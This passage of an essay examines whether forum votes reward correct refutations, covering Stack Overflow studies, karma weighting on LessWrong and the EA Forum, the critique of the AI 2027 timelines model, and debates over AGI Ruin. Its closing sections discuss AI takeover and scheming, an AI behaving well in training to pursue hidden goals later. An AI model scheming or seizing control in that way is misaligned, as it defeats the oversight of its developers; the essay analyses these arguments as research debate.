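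Votes can rank an insecure answer above a secure one when the insecure answer is more convenient and its flaws are hidden. Suppose readers upvote any answer that works for them and downvote any that doesn't. If the insecure solution works for 90% of readers and the secure one for 70%, then 100 voters give them scores of 80 and 40. Adding voters makes this wrong order more certain. The votes accurately reflect whether the code ran, but they don't measure whether it is safe. This explanation fits the SSL/TLS answers well, though Fischer and colleagues did not ask voters for their reasons.

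### Corrections that stay in the comments

An out-of-date answer is often easier to catch because anyone who knows the current version of the software may notice it at once. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied what happens after someone notices. They found 52,177 answers with a comment containing a word such as "deprecated" or "obsolete". In a random sample of these, about 75% were obsolete, and the researchers kept sampling until they had 669 confirmed cases.

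In the full set, 58.4% of the answers received such a comment within 24 hours, which suggests that they were already out of date when posted. The true share among all obsolete answers is probably lower, because people are more likely to comment on a new thread and the data leave out answers that became obsolete without anyone saying so.

Authors or other users updated only 20.5% of the 669 confirmed cases, and someone added a new, current answer in another 6.3%. When people reacted, they took 118 days on average. Askers had accepted 44.1% of the answers in the full set, and Zhang and colleagues found no case where the asker moved the accepted mark to a better answer.

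Good corrections were available, since 78.6% of the comments gave some evidence and 44.8% included a solution. Leaving an answer unchanged was not always a failure, because 63.8% of the obsolete answers remained usable for people with older software. That reason is weaker for answers about internet protocols, since a replaced protocol is usually out of use. Users had updated only 611 of the 10,793 answers that cited a superseded internet standard.

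These comments are refutations in the sense used here, and many were quick, correct and directly below the answer. But a comment doesn't change the answer's score, so the ranking changes only if readers then change their votes. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether readers did. Edits can also take years. Jallow and Bugiel describe a C snippet posted in January 2013 with three weaknesses. It was unchanged in December 2018, and by July 2020 an edit had fixed two of the weaknesses.

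### What voters go by

If many voters don't check an answer, they must be judging it some other way. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed 23 million votes from 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They recorded what each answer looked like just before a vote and fitted a model to predict which answer the voter would choose.

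The two strongest predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of the words in all the answers. An answer's own length had a slightly negative effect, so the advantage seems to come from filling more of the page than the other answers, not from being thorough. The author's reputation, the number of links and the text's readability mattered little. Voters depended more on position and word share as the number of answers increased from 2 to 20, which suggests they read less carefully when there was more to read.

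Good answers also rise to the top and may well be longer than bad ones, and Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these cues from quality. Their comparison of votes before and after acceptance is more convincing. Voters already favoured the answer that the asker would later accept, so voters and askers agree to some extent even without the acceptance mark. Once the answer had the mark, voters favoured it even more, although the mark does not improve an answer. The simplest explanation is that the later voters trusted the mark, although they may have been different people from the earlier voters.

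Askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did, so voters who follow the asker may be trusting someone who compared the answers less carefully than they would have.

Reputation is harder to study, because good authors earn more of it and also write better answers. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, used a method from economics called instrumental variables. They looked for something that affects an author's reputation but not the quality of the author's next answer, and chose the popularity of the questions the author had answered before. An answer to a widely read question earns more votes than an equally good answer to an obscure one, so some of an author's reputation is luck. The method has two steps:

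$$\text{badges}=a+b\times\text{popularity of past questions}+\text{error},$$

$$\text{score of new answer}=c+\beta\times\text{predicted badges}+\text{error}.$$

The first equation isolates the part of an author's badge count that comes from popular questions. The second estimates the effect $\beta$ of that part on the new answer's score. The estimate is valid only if past popularity has no other connection with the new answer. Dev and colleagues controlled for the popularity of the new question, but nobody can fully test the assumption. It would fail if, for example, better authors tended to choose popular questions.

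Gold badges had a large effect on votes, two to three times that of silver or bronze badges, while the reputation score itself had little effect. An ordinary regression would have underestimated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Gold badges therefore give established authors an advantage unrelated to the answer itself. Help Net Security's *Secure coding in Java* describes the consequence in a study of Java security questions, where some of the most upvoted answers were insecure and correct fixes were less visible because their authors had lower reputations.

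### Where readers can check for themselves

Dev and colleagues compared three communities: English, Mathematics and Super User, which is about computer problems. Gold badges had twice as much effect on votes in English as in Mathematics. The researchers suggest that judging an answer about English is more subjective. It makes sense that readers who can verify a proof would pay less attention to who wrote it.

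A second model estimated how an answer's early score and position affect its later votes. It used answer timing as the instrument, on the grounds that early answers get a head start whatever their quality. The table counts the first 5% of votes as early, and larger numbers mean stronger effects.

| Community | Effect of early score | Effect of early position |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.442 | 0.401 |
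| Mathematics | 0.359 | 0.483 |
| Super User | 0.800 | 1.209 |

Mathematics readers were the least influenced by early votes, but position affected them slightly more than it affected English readers. Being able to check answers evidently doesn't protect a community from position bias. The bias may do less harm in mathematics if readers check the first proof, find it correct, upvote it and leave without reading the second. But Dev and colleagues measured votes, not correctness, so their data can't show whether that happens.

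Other evidence is more favourable to votes. Dev and colleagues report that Tausczik and colleagues found a correlation on MathOverflow, a site for mathematicians, between contributors' professional and online reputations and the perceived quality of their contributions, though perceived quality is still readers' opinion. Bafatakis and colleagues found that Stack Overflow users preferred Python code that followed the language's style guide, a quality any experienced reader can see.

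One experiment suggests that an answer's score and position matter less when people read the answers. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) showed 91 people three imitation Stack Overflow threads with three answers each, in random order. One group also saw scores of 10, 3 and 0 beside the answers. Neither position nor score significantly affected how helpful participants found an answer, but explanatory comments at the start of sections of code raised the average rating by more than a point on a seven-point scale.

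Figl and colleagues told participants to read every answer, which ordinary visitors often don't do. All the code worked, so the experiment couldn't test whether readers would notice a mistake. It did show that people rate equally functional answers differently depending on how well they are explained. In a larger experiment by van der Linden and colleagues, which Figl and colleagues cite, surface features such as the score did affect which snippets developers chose, whether or not the code was secure.

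The most likely interpretation of these results is that votes do better when many voters can easily run the relevant check, and worse when a flaw doesn't show in ordinary use. This is an inference, because none of the studies directly compared votes on the two kinds of flaw. It would explain why votes favour tidy code but not secure code, and it would mean that votes can be a poor check even on claims that are checkable in principle. Trying out a snippet takes a minute, but following Distler and Garibaldi's argument takes training in representation theory, and readers have even less reason to look for an insecure cipher setting.

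Researchers could test this directly by taking answers to similar questions, adding program-stopping bugs to some and security holes to others, and comparing how much each kind of flaw lowers an answer's score.

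## How LessWrong and the EA Forum count votes

Readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum often vote on conceptual arguments, which they can't test by running code as Stack Overflow's voters could, so it matters more who votes and how much each vote counts. The two forums have almost the same voting rules because they used the same code until recently, according to *EA Forum Update* (Etherington, 2026). LessWrong converted its code in 2025, and the EA Forum began replacing its own in June 2026.

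Both sites call an item's score its karma, and a user's karma is the total score of their posts and comments. LessWrong asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, so a vote need not reflect whether the item is true. The EA Forum's voting norms address correctness a little more directly, since they list a relevant error as a reason to downvote.

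### Vote weight and the front page

A reader clicks once for an ordinary vote or holds the button down for a strong vote. The voter's karma determines how many points the vote adds or subtracts. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* list the same karma thresholds, and the table shows half of them.

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
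| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The weights of ordinary votes differ by at most a factor of two. Those of strong votes can differ by a factor of 16, but only if one voter has half a million karma. In the discussion under *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one EA Forum user objected that insiders get up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Nobody on that forum had 25,000 karma at the time, so the actual maximum was nine times.

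LessWrong's basic front-page ranking uses the Hacker News formula, so a post rises with its karma and sinks as it ages. The EA Forum similarly puts newer and higher-karma posts first. LessWrong also boosts posts about rationality and about understanding the world, a change the team made when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else.

*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes a second change, which gave logged-in readers half their list from this ranking and half from a recommendation engine that draws on more than ten years of posts. In an early test, the engine raised click rates by 20–30% by showing people the most clickbait-like posts. Votes didn't help screen these out, because readers voted on clickbait too and rarely voted in any case. To solve this, the team made the engine choose mostly older posts.

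Comments have a similar problem with timing. A reader of LessWrong's FAQ pointed out that early comments keep collecting votes while good late ones go unnoticed, and suggested ranking comments by

$$\frac{\text{upvotes}+a}{\text{page views since the comment appeared}+b},$$

where $a/b$ is the average number of upvotes per view. Suppose the average is one upvote per 50 views, with $a=1$ and $b=50$. An early comment with 40 upvotes from 2,000 views gets 0.020, and a late refutation with 6 upvotes from 100 views gets 0.047. The refutation would go first, although its score is much lower.

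The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers. Posts there automatically appear on LessWrong with two scores. A vote from someone with Alignment Forum voting rights changes both scores, while other readers' votes change only the LessWrong score. This resembles the separate expert rating that Arvan and colleagues recommend for crowd review. But agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers' votes count towards both.

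### Four users against thirty

Suppose a reply refutes a claim in a popular post. Thirty newcomers with less than 10 karma upvote it, and four users with 25,000 karma each give it a strong downvote. The score is

$$30\times1-4\times10=-10,$$

even though 88% of the voters approved of the reply. The newcomers can't answer in kind, because their strong votes are also worth one point. If the four had cast ordinary downvotes, the score would have been 22.

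The result therefore depends less on the vote weights than on who chooses to cast strong votes. Several high-karma users say they rarely give comments a strong vote because it would swamp everyone else's. This gives more influence to users who cast strong votes freely. A user with 100 karma who always votes strongly adds 3 points each time, while an ordinary vote from the highest-karma user adds only 2.

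Unequal weights also reduce the benefit of having many voters. For independent voters who are all equally accurate, the effective number of voters is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of voter $i$. Here that is $70^2/430$, or about 11 voters instead of 34. If everyone is right 60% of the time, an equal vote gets the right answer about 88% of the time and the weighted vote about 77%, counting ties as half.

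Weighting can still improve accuracy if the four have better judgement. If each newcomer is right 60% of the time, the weighted vote becomes more accurate than the equal one once each of the four is right about 75% of the time. Weights this unequal therefore help only if karma is a fairly good guide to judgement.

### The argument over weighting

LessWrong defends weighted voting by arguing that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new users. One of its developers contrasts this with Reddit, where a community's most upvoted posts often have little to do with its subject because they reached the site's front page and outsiders voted on them. Weighting is a reasonable response to the problem that a wider audience probably contains a smaller share of specialists. It also makes sockpuppets (fake accounts run by one person) less useful. Someone would need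 ten new accounts to match one strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma, and LessWrong bans people for using sockpuppets.

The main objection to weighted voting is that it leads to groupthink. In *Poll*, a question to EA Forum users, Howard (2025) worried that people with dominant views earn more karma, which gives them more power to upvote the same views. Toby Tremlett defended the system, saying that it helps keep moderation sustainable and that he usually agrees when voters push a post below zero.

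The loop Howard describes is real but weak, because vote weight grows much more slowly than karma. A user who goes from 1,000 to 10,000 karma gets a strong vote only 1.5 times as large. Vote weights also do less harm if the users with the most weight disagree with one another. One supporter pointed out that the EA Forum's highest-karma users include both staff of its main institutions and one of those institutions' harshest critics. Another user argued that people who dislike the system tend to leave, so a discussion on the forum will make it look more popular than it is.

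Czynski argues in *Weighted voting delenda est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed") that readers on any forum may trust a claim because a respected person made it, and that weighted votes extend this trust to everything respected people approve of. Readers also come to assume, Czynski says, that everyone else accepts those views. A member of the LessWrong team replied that new writers keep joining, doing well and changing the site's culture, with very little internal politics. The user who says they first proposed weighted voting on LessWrong now considers this social proof a big downside, though not necessarily a decisive one.

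Another reply to Czynski is that weighting votes by karma could still improve the ranking if high-karma users judge better on average, so a critic has to show that they don't. Leaving aside who made it, this reply seems right to me about the burden of proof.

Neither side has offered such evidence. The nearest comparison is Stack Overflow, where high reputation was only a weak sign that a user's answer was secure. But that result concerns how well users write answers, not how well they vote.

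Some users would keep the weights but limit strong votes. One noted that a comment with nine ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 scores −6, although three quarters of the voters upvoted it. He suggested counting at most a third of the votes on either side as strong when the site decides whether to hide an item. The three downvotes would then count as 9, 2 and 2, and the comment would score +5.

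Vote weight also contributes to score inflation, the tendency of newer posts to get higher scores than older posts of the same quality. Most of the rise may come from growth in readership. But fifty ordinary upvotes from the same readers add 50 points while those readers all have less than 1,000 karma, and 100 points once they have all passed it. A list of the highest-scoring posts of all time therefore favours recent ones, and comparing scores across years requires an adjustment.

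### Agreement votes

LessWrong tested new kinds of votes in *Open Thread—Jan 2022* and added agreement votes to all new comment threads that June. The EA Forum then adopted agreement votes too. A reader can upvote a comment as worth reading and separately mark it as wrong, or agree with a comment that adds nothing. This should help dissenters, since a well-argued but unpopular comment can keep a high score.

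The agreement score doesn't affect karma or the order of comments. A comment that readers find interesting but false can stay at the top with a negative agreement score, while a dull but correct reply with strong agreement can sit far down the page. Agreement votes thus give information about truth to people who have already found a comment, but they don't affect which comments readers see first.

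Agreement votes also apply only to comments, not posts, and a comment with several claims gets only one agreement score. If a comment makes three sound points and one bad calculation, a "disagree" could refer to the calculation or to the whole comment. One LessWrong user tried to get around this by posting each claim as a separate reply for people to vote on. In the discussion of *Forum feature update*, an EA Forum user suggested that people should generally split up long comments, but admitted that this would look odd at present.

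LessWrong's agreement score used the same vote weights as karma, and a single vote took one comment in the launch thread to −10. GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read the site, instead shows the ratio of agreeing to disagreeing votes, which is easier to interpret. The EA Forum later removed strong agreement votes when it merged agreement voting with a set of reactions.

Some users doubted from the start that voters would keep karma separate from agreement. One predicted that karma would usually follow agreement. Another said that negative agreement scores on his comments made him want to leave, whereas a protection for dissent should make dissenters more willing to stay.

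A user who plotted the two scores for EA Forum comments from 2022 found a strong correlation. People may give higher scores to comments they agree with. The correlation would be a good sign, though, if it arises because true comments tend to be both more useful and more convincing.

Part of the relationship between upvote and agreement scores comes from the number of voters. If 70% of voters upvote a comment and 70% agree with it, 100 voters on each question produce scores of 40 and 40, while 10 voters produce 4 and 4. Across many comments, the two scores will rise together even if nobody confuses quality with agreement. Comparing the share of upvotes with the share of agreement would remove this effect.

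### Voting again a year later

Ordinary votes come mostly in the first days after a post appears, before anyone has had much time to test it. LessWrong therefore holds a yearly Review, which it compares to peer review. Each winter, users review posts from the year before, so every post is between one and two years old. LessWrong asks reviewers, among other things, whether the post still affects their thinking and whether later work or criticism has invalidated it.

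The Review has three stages:

1. For two weeks users nominate posts, and a post needs two preliminary votes to go forward.
2. For four weeks they write and discuss reviews, and a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote.
3. For two weeks they vote with a limited budget of points, in which the cost of a vote rises faster than its strength.

This design corrects several faults of ordinary voting. It gives refutations time to appear, prompts people to write them, and discourages strong votes on everything. But only 168 of the 5,330 posts from 2022 reached the final vote, and 161 of those finished with a positive score. Since so few posts finish below zero, the Review mostly serves to choose which posts to honour. A flawed post that nobody nominates keeps its old score and gets no public verdict.

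In the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, the correlation between a post's karma from the original votes and its Review score was 0.355. Without one outlier, a post that voters had marked down because of its author, it was 0.425. Because there were only about 75 posts, the 95% interval for the second figure is wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.6. For the EA Forum's Decade Review, a user found a correlation of 0.47 between the final ranking and karma adjusted for inflation.

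A correlation of 0.425 means that karma accounts for about 18% of the variation in Review scores. The comparison covers only nominated posts, which leaves out most weak posts. Leaving them out usually lowers a correlation, which may explain why this one seems low for two votes by the same community. Readership pushes the correlation up, because people tend to vote for posts they have read, and posts with high karma get more readers.

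One reader noticed that the relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and unclear above that. This could be due to herding or to an old rule that automatically gave every vote the voter's full weight until June 2018.

None of these figures measures how well karma predicts whether a post is correct. The Review shows whether a community still respects a post, and many of the voters also upvoted it the first time. If they share a mistaken premise, a post that relies on it can do well in both votes. A correct post can also lose support because its topic has gone out of fashion. Testing whether voters favor correct claims would require following particular disputes, such as the one over the forecast *AI 2027*, and checking how voters treated objections that proved correct.

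There has been one small attempt to compare karma with a judgement made outside the voting. Nuño Sempere estimated the research value of early winners of the EA Forum Prize, and another user compared his estimates with the posts' karma. The correlation was 0.4, but with only eight posts it was not statistically significant ($p=0.3$).

### Gwern's coin flips

The experiments with fake votes on other sites don't show whether LessWrong's readers are also easily swayed. Gwern Branwen's *LW anchoring experiment* tested this in 2012, before the site had weighted votes. After publishing a post, he flipped a coin and used a second account to leave a comment that began with either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted". He added a stock reason, such as "just enough math" or "not enough math", but did not vote. He also recruited other frequent posters to do the same, and recorded each post's karma after 30 days.

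The experiment covered 17 posts. The eight with a positive comment averaged 44 points, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. One post in the positive group had 120 points, and without it that group's average falls to 33. A rank test gave $p=0.11$ with that post and $p=0.20$ without it, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Gwern also fitted a model that gave a tiny p-value, but the model assumed that the variance of the scores equals their average. Among posts with a negative comment, the variance was more than six times the average, so the p-value is not reliable.

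With so few posts, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. Excluding the outlier, the scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 16. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference would have to be about 22 points, which is more than the average score of the posts with a negative comment. A 25% effect, like the one Muchnik and colleagues found for a fake upvote, would be about 5 points here, and detecting it would take around 150 posts in each group. The results are therefore consistent with either no effect or one as large as those found on other sites.

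The planted comments' own scores gave a clearer result. Empty criticism averaged about −6.4 and empty praise about −0.3. The estimated difference was 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 10.4. Gwern concluded that LessWrong users are hostile to badly argued criticism but not to fluffy praise.

Readers were right to downvote criticism with no content, but they mostly let praise with no content pass. If they apply the same double standard to short comments that are correct, a critic has to explain an objection at length to avoid losing karma, while a supporter can just say that the post is good. The experiment included no sound criticism, so it can't show whether readers would also have downvoted a real refutation.

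## Whether votes have surfaced valid refutations in disputes about AI risk

Gwern's planted comments contained no real arguments, so they can't show how forum voters treat a sound refutation. Past disputes about AI risk can show this if there is a way to tell which refutations were sound. Fischer and colleagues had a published list of security rules for judging Java code, but nobody has a similar list for judging the claim that a capable AI would seek power.

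The best substitute is an error that anyone can reproduce, such as a bug or a wrong sum. Such an error settles only the checkable part of an argument, though, and the conclusion may not depend on that part. A concession by the author is also good evidence, since few people like admitting mistakes in public. But some authors concede small points to seem reasonable, and others never concede anything, so the lack of a concession means little.

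A later event can settle a forecast, but this may take years, and it tests the conclusion more than the reasoning. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of two people who expect the same AI benchmark scores but disagree about when AI will match humans, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about that. Their disagreement would remain even if both forecast the scores accurately.

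### The model behind AI 2027

One dispute provides all three kinds of evidence. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, depending on what governments do, may then kill everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The story had several research supplements, including a computer model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

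The simpler of the model's two methods extended a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times people doing various tasks. An AI's 80% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes and calculated when it would reach the threshold each forecaster chose. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years.

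The forecasters gave between 40% and 45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T+T(1-\alpha)+\dots+T(1-\alpha)^{n-1}=\frac{T}{\alpha}\left(1-(1-\alpha)^n\right).$$

The total time for $n$ doublings never exceeds $T/\alpha$, however large $n$ gets. With the model's central values of $T=4.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029.

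On 19 June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointing out that the date when it reaches an infinite horizon doesn't depend on how capable AI is today. The table illustrates this. It counts a month as about 167 working hours and leaves out the model's allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Starting horizon and threshold | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
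|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

An AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of work would be useless, yet on this curve it is just 15 months behind one that can do 15 minutes of work. A Reddit user had already tried the 15-nanosecond figure in the full simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many of the simulated runs used other curves.

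The second fault concerned the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. The model set it at about 1.1 in 2025 and, in Lifland's version, 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive. Halfway between those points, the code used the geometric mean, $\sqrt{1.1\times8.5}\approx3.06$. When titotal ran the same formula backwards, it gave a speed-up of around 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down that year. It also implied that research had sped up by about 66% since 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools was 3–30%.

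Other faults were in how the team presented its work. The second and preferred method supposedly began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but the code never used the fit, and each forecaster had entered their own dates. A graph that members of the team shared as the forecast's prediction didn't come from the model. One argument for the superexponential curve, that companies now release models sooner after training them, pointed towards slower progress.

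titotal also drew two curves that fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. On one the horizon became infinite by 2030, and on the other it had reached only a few months.

titotal also made a mistake in the critique, accusing the team of leaving a parameter out of its write-up. After finding the parameter in another table, titotal corrected the post and apologised.

### What the forecasters conceded

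Lifland replied within five hours, also on Kokotajlo's behalf. He agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped the argument about release dates, and awarded titotal $500 under a bounty scheme for critics. He at first denied that the critique would move their overall median much, but later added a note saying that it plausibly would.

In December, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) gave a fuller answer in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, tracing the odd speed-ups to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up above 1, which gives $1+\sqrt{0.1\times7.5}\approx1.87$ at the halfway point instead of 3.06. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

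Peter Johnson, another critic who received $500, had found further problems. After the team made all the fixes and a few improvements of its own, the simpler method's median under Lifland's estimates moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

They conceded nothing about the shape of the curve, and even said they should have put more weight on superexponential growth. They argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of computing power and better algorithms can produce such an AI, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also argue that long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than doubling it from one minute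 to two.

These are reasonable arguments for a curve that steepens eventually, but they don't show that it was already steepening at 15 minutes, or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various doublings would be without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

They reply to the nanosecond example that a weaker AI would also have a longer doubling time. Under the model's 10% rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling. That removes the absurd result, but it shows even more clearly that the forecast depends on today's doubling time. The model's 80% range for today's doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite horizon 25 to 90 months away.

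### Objections to the critique

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, published the most detailed defence from outside the team, *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He praised the critique's substance but objected to the word "bad" in its title, which he thought served to lower the forecast's status. A LessWrong commenter answered that the *AI 2027* team had also sought status, through storytelling and a media campaign, and that Mowshowitz hadn't complained about that.

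His main technical objection was that titotal held a forecast to the standards of physics. People have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, so a rough model may be better than none. He also thought some of the faults didn't matter, because nobody would use the model with a 15-nanosecond horizon, and a curve meant to describe future feedback loops needn't fit the past.

But he accepted that the model had too little uncertainty in its parameters, that the backwards calculation of the speed-up had exposed a real inconsistency, and that much of the second method was guesswork. He thought the criticisms changed "only the price" and left the fundamental findings alone. That may be right for the story as a whole, but a shift of more than two years is a large correction to a model whose output is a date.

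On the EA Forum, Ben West asked what less shoddy model people should use for their decisions. Gregory Lewis replied that the point of the critique was instead that the work it criticized shouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already believe its conclusion. Both comments scored well, West's at 23 and Lewis's at 37.

### Scores and what they reflect

Kokotajlo's LessWrong page lists *AI 2027* at 657 points. Titotal's critique appeared there eleven weeks later and reached 376 points, according to titotal's page. It also reached 286 on the EA Forum. The scores are from different dates, so their ratio is only approximate. Still, a regular reader of either forum would have had little trouble finding the critique, even though it was almost as long as the write-up it criticised.

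This is the clearest case of these forums surfacing a refutation that was at least partly valid, but it's weaker evidence that voters can recognise one. Lifland had read a draft, and titotal said near the top that Lifland agreed with some of it. Lifland's public reply, with its list of mistakes and its bounty, came the same day. Most voters therefore knew that he accepted part of the criticism, and they could upvote it without opening the code.

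Private review had done worse than voting at surfacing titotal's criticisms of *AI 2027*. Hundreds of people reportedly commented on drafts, but Lifland wrote that almost none of them looked at the timelines write-up and that nobody raised those criticisms. The timelines model had taken perhaps 5% as much effort as the story. A high score on the critique also did not help the hundreds of thousands of people who read *AI 2027* on its website and never visited a forum.

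### A faulty model can still give the right date

Because of the bug, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 at the halfway point, where the interpolation Lifland intended gives 1.87. This error counts against the model's soundness regardless of how closely AI progress has matched its forecast.

A late arrival of superhuman coders would not show that titotal was right about the curve, because the model gave probabilities and one outcome is only weak evidence about those. Arrival by the end of 2027 would favour the original 55% over the corrected 30% by less than two to one, and no arrival by then would favour the corrected figure by about 1.6 to one.

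The forecasters graded their own story in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). They estimated that AI had progressed about 70–90% as fast as in the story, depending on which measures one counts and how one combines them. They judged that the section on early 2026, on the automation of coding, had held up very well. The story was wrong that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by then, and the story's leading company had better security than the real ones. The biggest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

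That is a good record for such a detailed forecast, but the people who made the forecast also reported the record and chose the measures. The story also contains many details its writers didn't expect to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had aimed for the most likely course on the big questions and then had to pick specifics. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs adopt.

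The story's success is weak evidence about the model, because the story didn't come from it. In a discussion on LessWrong, Kokotajlo recalled that the team had chosen 2027 early on, based on his median at the time and a crude version of the later calculations. Further modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication, but rewriting everything would have taken too long, and 2027 was still his single most likely year. The model served mostly as a check on the story, though many readers had assumed it was the source.

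The team's later models moved in titotal's direction on several points. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point. The bug had inflated those speed-ups. By mid-2026 the team no longer relied on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* lists the method's "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation and that people disagree strongly about the superexponential curve. Lifland also noted that when the old model gave December 2028, he distrusted it enough to use 2030 as his own median, and that 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

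### "AGI Ruin" and its critics

Most disputes about AI risk have no code to check. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He argues that alignment, meaning getting an AI to want what its makers intend, has to work on the first critical try because nobody would survive to correct a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals.

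Two weeks later the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI could take over, perhaps irreversibly. But he thought Yudkowsky often treated "we must succeed on the first critical try" as if it meant "we can't learn from experience before then". Christiano argued that researchers can study failures in weaker systems, where mistakes aren't fatal.

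Christiano is right that the second statement doesn't follow from the first. But Yudkowsky's list includes another premise that would connect them, which is that methods that work on weak systems will tend to break on much stronger ones. Both men accept that the last step allows no second attempt. They disagree about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and that question is still open.

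Yudkowsky's and Christiano's posts each scored roughly 900, among the highest scores on LessWrong, so voters clearly didn't suppress Christiano's dissent. However, Christiano was already one of the best-known people in the field, he shared much of Yudkowsky's concern, and his post listed many disagreements without arguing for them at length. Its score may reflect voters' trust in him as much as any checking of his points.

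A narrower challenge came from titotal. "AGI Ruin" described an AI that kills people with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material. In September 2023 titotal reviewed the research behind this idea and argued that it had largely stalled. titotal's page shows that post at 161 points. A follow-up in December disputed Yudkowsky's claim that living things are weak because static cling, not strong chemical bonds, holds their proteins together. Strong covalent bonds do join the chain of a protein, but defenders replied that Yudkowsky meant the weaker forces that keep the chain folded.

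The follow-up scored only 36, although its central fact was much easier to check than anything in the timelines critique. It drew 42 comments, so people saw it. Perhaps many readers thought the point too small to matter, since an AI could kill people without nanotechnology. A correct objection can score low because voters think it false or because they think it unimportant, and the score alone doesn't show which.

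### The counting argument

Another dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report discussed a counting argument for expecting scheming. According to the argument, many possible goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, and only a few would make it behave well sincerely. If training could result in any goal that produces good behaviour, it would therefore probably result in one that leads to scheming.

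In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that the same kind of counting would imply that neural networks nearly always fail on new data. Of the functions that fit a set of training data, far more fail on new data than work on it. Yet neural networks usually do work on new data, so something is wrong with the reasoning.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the parallel case should count the ways to implement each function, and that simple functions have many more of them. Suppose a program of $\ell$ bits can be followed by any other bits. It then accounts for $2^{L-\ell}$ of all strings of $L$ bits. If a general rule takes 200 bits and a table of memorised answers takes 1,000, the rule accounts for $2^{800}$ times as many strings as each table. Even if there were $2^{700}$ different tables, the rule would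 still account for $2^{100}$ times as many strings as all of them combined.

Counted this way, the method correctly predicts that networks can generalise, so Belrose and Pope's example doesn't refute it. But the corrected count is no longer enough to show that scheming is likely. That also requires evidence that scheming programs are simpler, or that training favours them in some other way, and a list of possible goals doesn't provide it. Belrose and Pope were right about the simplest version of the argument, but they overstated their result by writing "no evidence" in the title.

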